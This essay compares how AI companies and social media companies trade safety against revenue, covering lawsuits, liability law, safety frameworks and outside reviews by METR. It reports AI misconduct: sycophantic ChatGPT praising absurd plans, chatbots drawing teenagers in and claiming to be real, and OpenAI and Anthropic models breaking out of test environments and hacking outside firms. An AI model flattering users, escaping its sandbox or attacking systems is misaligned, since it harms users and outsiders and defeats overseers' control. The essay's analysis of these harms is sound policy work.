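In 2024 Appel wrote that the prominent AI companies leaned towards subscriptions with a free tier. Some have since moved towards advertising, as on social media. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads they see, and early in 2026 OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic has said it will keep ads out of Claude. On advertising, the analogy with social media companies is closest for Meta and weakest for Anthropic, and OpenAI is moving towards Meta. Sanders and Schneier foresaw a problem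 that feeds don't have. People learn to scroll past ads on a results page, but in a conversation they may be unable to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because its maker paid.

### User approval and competition

A chatbot can end up telling people what they want to hear even if its developer sells no advertising. Developers refine chatbots partly by collecting ratings of their answers, training software to predict which answers people will rate highly, and adjusting the chatbot to produce more of those. People often like to hear that they are right, so this process can make a chatbot too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. Developers choose how much approval counts, much as social media companies choose the weights in a feed, and the chatbot can become flattering without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT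 noticeably sycophantic.

In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and build dependence. They also accuse it of rushing out new models with too little safety testing. Sycophancy can arise without any such plan, and it makes a chatbot worse at tasks where a wrong answer is expensive. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, whereas Facebook had none to reduce compulsive use.

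Competition affects both industries in much the same way, as Anthropic's record shows. In 2023 the company published a safety framework, with rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. It promised not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. No large social media company made a comparable promise before its products had done much harm, and this difference favours AI companies. But such a promise is easy to keep until a company is close to training or deploying a model that would break it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of the commitment. Its chief scientist said that promises by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

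That article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, treats the change as history repeating itself. The comparison is fair about the pressure, since Meta used similar reasoning to defend the rival clause in its 2026 settlement, but less fair to the new policy, which commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Outsiders could also see exactly which promise Anthropic had withdrawn, whereas they learned about Instagram's retreat from hiding like counts largely from leaked files.

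### Companies in both groups

The fifth premise hardly relies on analogy for companies that work in both industries. Meta and Google develop leading AI models, and xAI bought the social network X in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* notes that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Snap, TikTok and X all use generative AI in their advertising products. Meta's past conduct is direct evidence about how Mark Zuckerberg weighs safety against growth, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has different owners and customers. OpenAI is somewhere between them, and in 2025 it hired Fidji Simo, a former head of the Facebook app, to run its consumer business.

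AI companies have lobbied on opposing sides of regulation, as social media companies did, notably over the Kids Online Safety Act. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A company that lobbies for binding rules may still break its voluntary ones, but its lobbying makes collective restraint easier, because a law would also bind its rivals.

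### What the companies know

AI companies can learn about some harms more directly than platforms could. Meta had to survey people to find out how they felt, whereas a chatbot company often has a written record of what a troubled user said. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many people turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy. But OpenAI published its estimate, while Meta left its 2018 finding about mild problems with Facebook use out of its published paper.

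Leading developers also commonly publish safety test results alongside new models. This should encourage restraint, because a company will find a danger harder to ignore once it has described it in public. But publishing also gives plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew, so AI companies, like social media companies, have an incentive to study less or publish less. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a case in which voluntary disclosure fell short. Many companies joined a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful.

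### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words?

Section 230 delayed social media companies being held legally accountable for harm, but AI companies have a much weaker claim to its protection because their products write the content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, according to Reason. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that, by October 2025, no company had invoked Section 230 in the lawsuits over harm from chatbots.

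The closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had fallen for fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the text and images. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, explains that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court said that "literally generating" an ad went beyond what Section 230 protects, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote in July 2026 that courts were becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of such cases. A company could still argue that its chatbot is a separate speaker and that the company is not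 responsible for the chatbot's words. Law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that this would leave a libelled person with nobody to sue.

Companies have therefore relied more on the First Amendment. The leading ruling came in May 2025, in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using Character.AI, a companion chatbot. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, and she kept Google in the case over its alleged role in developing the product, WUFT (2025) reported. The case later settled without a final ruling on the question. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman mocked the order's criticism that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

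Civil liberties groups generally side with the companies on whether chatbot output is protected speech, and they compare chatbots to other media rather than to social media. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology likens them to video games, which the Supreme Court held in 2011 to be protected speech, and warns that without such protection a government could dictate which views a chatbot may express. FIRE, a free-speech group, compares them to the printing press. Volokh argues that great literature is emotionally manipulative too, and that no jury should decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too favourably. Matthew Bergman, who represents families suing Character.AI, answers that a chatbot's output is statistical correlation and expresses no person's thoughts. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, points out that even if the output is speech, some speech, such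 as threats and incitement, is unprotected.

These comparisons bear on what a government may forbid, not on whether a company will hold back. A game studio that earned more when players became dependent on its games would have much the same incentive as a chatbot company. But whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output affects the size of the likely penalty. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, such protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff could meet the strict test for incitement to violence. AI companies would then have stronger legal protection than platforms ever had, because Congress can amend Section 230 by an ordinary vote but can't amend the First Amendment that way.

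AI companies could also end up with neither Section 230 nor First Amendment protection. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a feed reflects users' own interests and so does not express the platform's views. The platforms have appealed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) infers that a feature that generates new material could lose Section 230 protection, because the company made the material, and First Amendment protection as well. The inference about Section 230 is sound, but the one about the First Amendment is doubtful because a composed answer looks more like expression than a feed does. The best support for the First Amendment inference is Judge Conway's provisional order.

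### Product or service?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and AI companies deny that chatbots are products. In lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, that it is not defective, and that the company is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replied that free speech does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

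Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that Character.AI is a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reads the order as treating the app as a product when the alleged defect is in its design, not in the ideas it expresses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The two readings are compatible in practice, because a ruling at the start of a case decides only whether the plaintiff may continue. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would remove the doubt by applying product liability law to AI systems.

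The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a feed. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but sycophancy, which comes from design choices in training, reaches the user only as words. Lawyers may therefore prefer claims like one of those in *Raine v. OpenAI*, that ChatGPT failed to disengage, because a company can make its software stop a conversation without anyone deciding which ideas it may express.

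Defamation suits don't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product, and they have had mixed results so far. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI won a Georgia case in May 2025 because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and the company had worked to reduce errors. The ruling gives developers a reason to do both, though warnings cost less. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck's evidence that Google deliberately built in a bias came from the chatbot itself. The judge declined to dismiss the theory before the two sides exchanged evidence. Under a standard that lenient, plaintiffs will often get to see internal documents.

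### Courts and legislators who remember

Instagram had been running for 13 years when the states filed their federal lawsuit against Meta in 2023. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At a discount rate of 8%, a company would count the same penalty about twice as heavily if it came nine and a half years sooner. The later state complaints also reuse claims from the case against Meta, including those about false promises of safety and the collection of children's data.

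In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 private lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles court had handled claims against the social media platforms in much the same way. The delay that made harm profitable for social media companies may therefore be shorter for AI companies, although none of the OpenAI cases has yet shown what a jury would award.

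AI companies have also adopted the platforms' legal tactics. xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that penalises companies whose tools create nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce the law while the case continues. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which is defending the law, the judge noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. As with NetChoice's lawsuits, the suit is a weaker test of the company's intentions than whether it blocks the images voluntarily.

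### Everyday harm and severe risk

AI companies most resemble social media companies in the everyday harm they can do to users, such as dependence on a chatbot, bad medical advice or encouragement of a delusion. These injuries happen to one person at a time, and often enough for a company to notice a pattern. Injured people can sue, a few test cases can indicate what the remaining claims are worth, and the company can change its product before most of the eventual harm has occurred. Social media's record shows that this process can be slow but does eventually put pressure on companies.

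Severe risks from AI differ from social media harms in that the first serious case could be a catastrophe, with no earlier injured plaintiffs to warn the company or force it to pay. These risks include misuse, such as someone using an AI model to attack a power grid, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Appel cites the journalist Jacob Stern for the view that the analogy with social media is incomplete partly because AI's destructive potential may be far greater.

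Liability also has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. The economist Steven Shavell listed this in 1984 among the reasons for regulating some dangers in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. Here is how it works with invented numbers, for a company worth $500 billion and courts that always award full damages:

| | Everyday harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A million people a year each lose $10,000 | A disaster costs $10 trillion |
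| Chance in a given year | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Most the company could pay | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected liability per year | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion a year and would halve either kind of harm. Even a selfish company would adopt it against everyday harm, because it would save the company $5 billion in damages. The measure would prevent just as much expected damage if used against severe harm, but a selfish company would refuse because it would save only $0.25 billion. Real courts are slower and less certain than the ones assumed here, which weakens both incentives further.

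A catastrophe might also ruin the company that caused it, so some people expect AI companies to show more restraint than platforms did. Responsible Care modestly supports this view, since chemical firms in that programme reduced accidents, which wreck their own plants, but not pollution. Shareholders, though, can lose at most $500 billion, whether through ruin or liability, and the two losses can't be added together because a company can only lose everything once. Executives may care more than shareholders do, since a sufficiently bad disaster could kill them and their families. But an executive who expects rivals to build the same system may conclude that stopping would give up the profit and leave most of the danger in place. Many kinds of misuse also would not harm the developer at all. Rohingya refugees alleged that Facebook had promoted violence against them in Myanmar, far from its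 offices, and their lawsuit failed.

Severe risks can still give some warning. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's software agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its models had breached three companies during security tests. Techdirt discussed both episodes alongside a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. It is often unclear which person that is. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI separately challenges its testing of autonomous agents, so a state can act after a near miss rather than wait for thousands of victims. But liability is expensive because of damages, which are small when a near miss causes little harm.

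Some industries learn more from near misses by collecting reports of them. In American aviation, manufacturers and airlines send incident reports to Mitre, a federally funded research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. CSIS credits the system with significantly improving safety, partly because companies can report a problem without giving the information directly to a competitor or regulator. For AI, California instead requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents directly to the state and to publish their safety frameworks, under a law that took effect in January 2026. A company could owe up to $1 million per violation long before any disaster, but that is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

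## How AI companies have responded to harm from their products

AI companies have already faced some choices between safety and revenue. When chatbots harmed individual users, most of the companies responded much as social media companies had, by making changes after a death, a lawsuit or a leak, though often within months. On severe risks, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot each gave something up before their models had caused any known disaster. Social media companies' record has no close parallel. But Anthropic has also weakened a central safety promise, and many of the newest safeguards followed a run of security failures in 2026.

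### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families later brought similar cases.

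Much less is public about what Character.AI knew than about what Meta knew, because Garcia's case ended before a trial could bring out internal documents. In October 2026 a coalition of states told a court that the company had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No court has tested that claim. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had one early warning. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's executives had refused to release a chatbot the two built there, at one point because it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google held back without a lawsuit prompting it to, but it released a chatbot of its own within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

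Around the time Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide hotline. It added a separate model for teenagers that December and weekly reports for parents the next spring. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how such conversations affect teenagers, even when filters work perfectly. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users and that it expected some of them to leave.

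Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors counts as self-restraint, since the company lost users and no law required the ban. None of the social media platforms' voluntary changes went as far as closing the main product to minors. But Character.AI acted 20 months after Setzer's death, with several lawsuits pending. The FTC had begun an inquiry the month before, and just one day before the ban, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

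In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The parties had 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The final dismissal came in October.

That month Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy. It blamed high development costs and reported more than $50 million in debt, while Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of its assets (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In December another bidder bought the app and the continuing business for $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026).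 There is no public evidence of how much the ban on minors or the lawsuits contributed to the failure, so we can't conclude that either safety measures or recklessness ruined the company.

The bankruptcy is a small example of how a company's assets limit what it can pay for harm. If Disney also paid $20 million, the two sales would raise $44.7 million, less than the debts the company reported. Anyone who still has a claim must compete with the company's other creditors.

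Character.AI may also have kept something of value from the teenagers it excluded, in the form of models trained on their conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised testers that anything they shared would stay private, although the company trains its models on users' conversations. Kentucky alleges that the company trained on children's personal disclosures without their parents' consent. Character.AI says the bankruptcy sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. But deleting the conversations would not remove what the models learned from them, and the states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. The FTC set a precedent in 2022 when it ordered the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms it had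 built with children's data.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, although nobody had sued over it and no law required the company to act.

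OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so the company released it, a decision it later called wrong. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to return to the new version daily.

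In that decision, OpenAI gave more weight to a measured gain in use than to a worry it had not measured, as a social media company's product team might have done. It is harder to find a parallel for the quick reversal, since Facebook took years to undo the parts of its 2018 feed that rewarded quarrels. But the harm from OpenAI's product was easier to see, because anyone could post a ridiculous answer, and the company had a commercial reason to fix it. The episode is therefore better evidence that some faults get fixed quickly than that OpenAI was willing to lose money for safety.

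Customers sometimes object to changes that make a product safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests. Many users said they missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

### Adam Raine and parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so it played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, blaming the design of GPT-4o itself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use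 by getting around its safeguards.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still say something terrible the next time. If the complaint describes the flags correctly, OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene, though possibly no employee had read it. That may be more damning than a survey that reaches the chief executive, because the information concerned an identifiable boy while he was still alive.

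On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and launched them on September 29. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, and OpenAI can alert them to signs of acute distress. These tools probably cost the company very little, and they depend on parents to set them up. Very few parents did so on Snapchat. OpenAI later decided to estimate users' ages and apply teenage protections automatically, which should reach far more people. It announced that plan hours before Raine's father testified to the Senate, and began to carry it out in January 2026.

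### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave complimenting a shirtless eight-year-old on his body as an example of an acceptable response. Reuters separately reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties had died after falling while hurrying to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot, which had told him it was real and given him an address.

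Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules in writing, so the company's knowledge of them is documented. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks after the article, with a Senate inquiry under way and 44 attorneys general demanding answers, the company said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers.

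In January 2026, with New Mexico's trial against the company about to begin, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Reuters reported that the state had filed internal messages in the case, including one in which an employee said staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off and AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. Even on a generous reading, Meta launched companions for teenagers without a control its own staff had requested, after years of litigation over Instagram. This case is the closest match to the social media record, as one would expect from the same company under the same chief executive.

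### Chatbot lawsuits and laws at the end of 2026

People and states are suing OpenAI faster than courts can resolve the cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states sued that same week, and Florida had sued earlier. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so their suits are closer to one judgement about OpenAI than to eight independent ones.

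The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Their examples include a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say the company did not keep, and its description of ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. As with TikTok in Texas, a company could respond to such an accusation by promising less.

The first laws aimed at companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are talking to software. California's also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Character.AI's ban therefore went beyond what either state required.

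In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test the chatbots and make money from them. It used its power to study industries, which cannot by itself lead to a fine. The agency has since gone further, confirming in October 2026 that it had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported.

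### Giving up capability or sales in advance

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence against the prediction that AI companies will treat risk as social media companies did. In April 2026 the company said the model was too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

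Anthropic gave up roughly two months of general sales of Mythos, its best product. No law required the delay, no victim had sued, and the harm it was meant to prevent had not happened. Some people suspected that the claims of danger were partly marketing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its improvement at finding them was unclear. The delay probably also improved Anthropic's reputation with governments and large customers. Anthropic may not have delayed for that reason, but the benefit makes the delay weaker evidence of what the company would do if restraint brought only losses.

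*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of commercially costly safety measures. The list includes the delay, strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Amodei said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that these measures were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

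Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that it removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept most of the improvement:

(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 48 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 83%

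The choice of method matters because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can remove a model's refusals, but teaching it something it never learned takes more work. A determined group could still do that work, and a model that scores 81% could still be harmful. Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of capability with no known lawsuit prompting it, but gave up only a sixth of the capability it could have.

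### The warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no safeguards, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI also missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, according to the company's technical report, cited in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

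The OpenAI case shows a clearer sequence than most of the Meta files. The employees' warning reached people who could act on it, they gave the release schedule as their reason for not acting, and the harm that followed was close to what the employees had feared. The account rests partly on unnamed employees. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety concern seriously but needs to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development.

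OpenAI's response to the scandal was expensive. It paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". No social media platform in the record abandoned a flagship product after a near miss. OpenAI's loss may have been brief, though, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

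In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during security tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, to review. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened because an outside partner had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic had gone more than six months without noticing that one of its models had broken into a real system, though it had not ignored a warning in this case.

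In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this in a letter and said they feared that colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly about safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to report concerns, because people decide what to report partly by watching what happened to the last person who did.

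### Weaker promises

AI companies have made their safety frameworks more flexible as their models have become more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any relaxation.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed Anthropic's retreats, including its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to slow or stop development unilaterally. He also criticised a letter to Congress in which the company blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those its developers intended. Anthropic later walked back the letter. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the new framework as necessary for flexibility but agreed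 that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

Anthropic withdrew its promise before publicly reaching the point at which it would have had to keep it. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. Still, judging by the social media record, one would expect the withdrawal but not the delay of Mythos two months later. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety case by case but no longer willing to commit to them in advance.

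### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic invited outside criticism of its risk assessments well before the failures of 2026. In October 2025 it published a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), together with an independent review by METR. METR also reviewed Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). No social media company is known to have voluntarily published such direct criticism of its own safety claims.

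Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

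METR's next two reviews dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more dangerous faster than anyone can test them. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for this danger among its policy changes. A threshold that the company can revise helps it organise its work, but constrains it much less than one set by somebody else.

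METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its power of redaction to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. By contrast, Meta's researchers alleged that lawyers had secretly edited their findings.

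By then Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Under *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations, including METR, but it can ask them to delay publication. Both announcements came after the summer's break-ins and the White House accord, so neither is clear evidence of voluntary restraint. Given Anthropic's earlier reviews, its step looks more like an extension of existing policy, while OpenAI's looks more like a response to the scandal.

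Unlike nuclear inspectors, these assessors have no regulator behind them that can shut down a model. Their findings will influence a company only if it fears how customers, courts or legislators might use them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

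The accord is legally voluntary, but the companies signed it at the request of a president who could regulate them, after several of them had admitted that their models had attacked outsiders. It mentions future laws, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies may have hoped that a lenient agreement would make a stricter one less likely, though they could still have intended to keep their commitments.

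An executive order of June 2026 had led to a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. The administration kept the framework confidential, which made it harder for the public to judge than the accord. A coalition letter from ARI (2026), an AI policy group, urged Trump to publish it. The accord is public, and Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. Like the accord, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without penalties, and membership did nothing measurable to reduce emissions. Any advantage the accord has over that programme will depend on whether the auditors can report a failure publicly and what happens to the company if they do.

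### How the cases compare

In the table, a case fits the social media pattern if the company made a significant safety change only after a lawsuit, a legal threat or a scandal, or if it withdrew a safeguard under commercial pressure. The table covers cases that attracted attention, so the number in each category doesn't measure how often AI companies restrain themselves.

| Case | Cost to the company | Lawsuit, legal threat or scandal first? | Does it fit the pattern? |
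|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, 2025 | Some of its teenage users, who were under 10% of the total | Yes, deaths, lawsuits and an FTC inquiry | Yes, though the change was unusually large |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering update, 2025 | Probably some daily use | Public ridicule, but no lawsuit over the update | No, because it acted in three days |
| OpenAI adds parental controls, 2025 | Probably very little | Yes, the Raine lawsuit | Yes |
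| Meta restricts chatbots for teenagers, 2025–26 | Some teenage use | Yes, the Reuters report and a coming trial | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its promise to slow or stop alone, 2026 | None; it removed a constraint | No; it cited competition | Yes |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months of general sales | No | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and withholds a model, 2026 | Probably large, but brief | Yes, its models' attacks on outsiders | Yes, though the response was costly |
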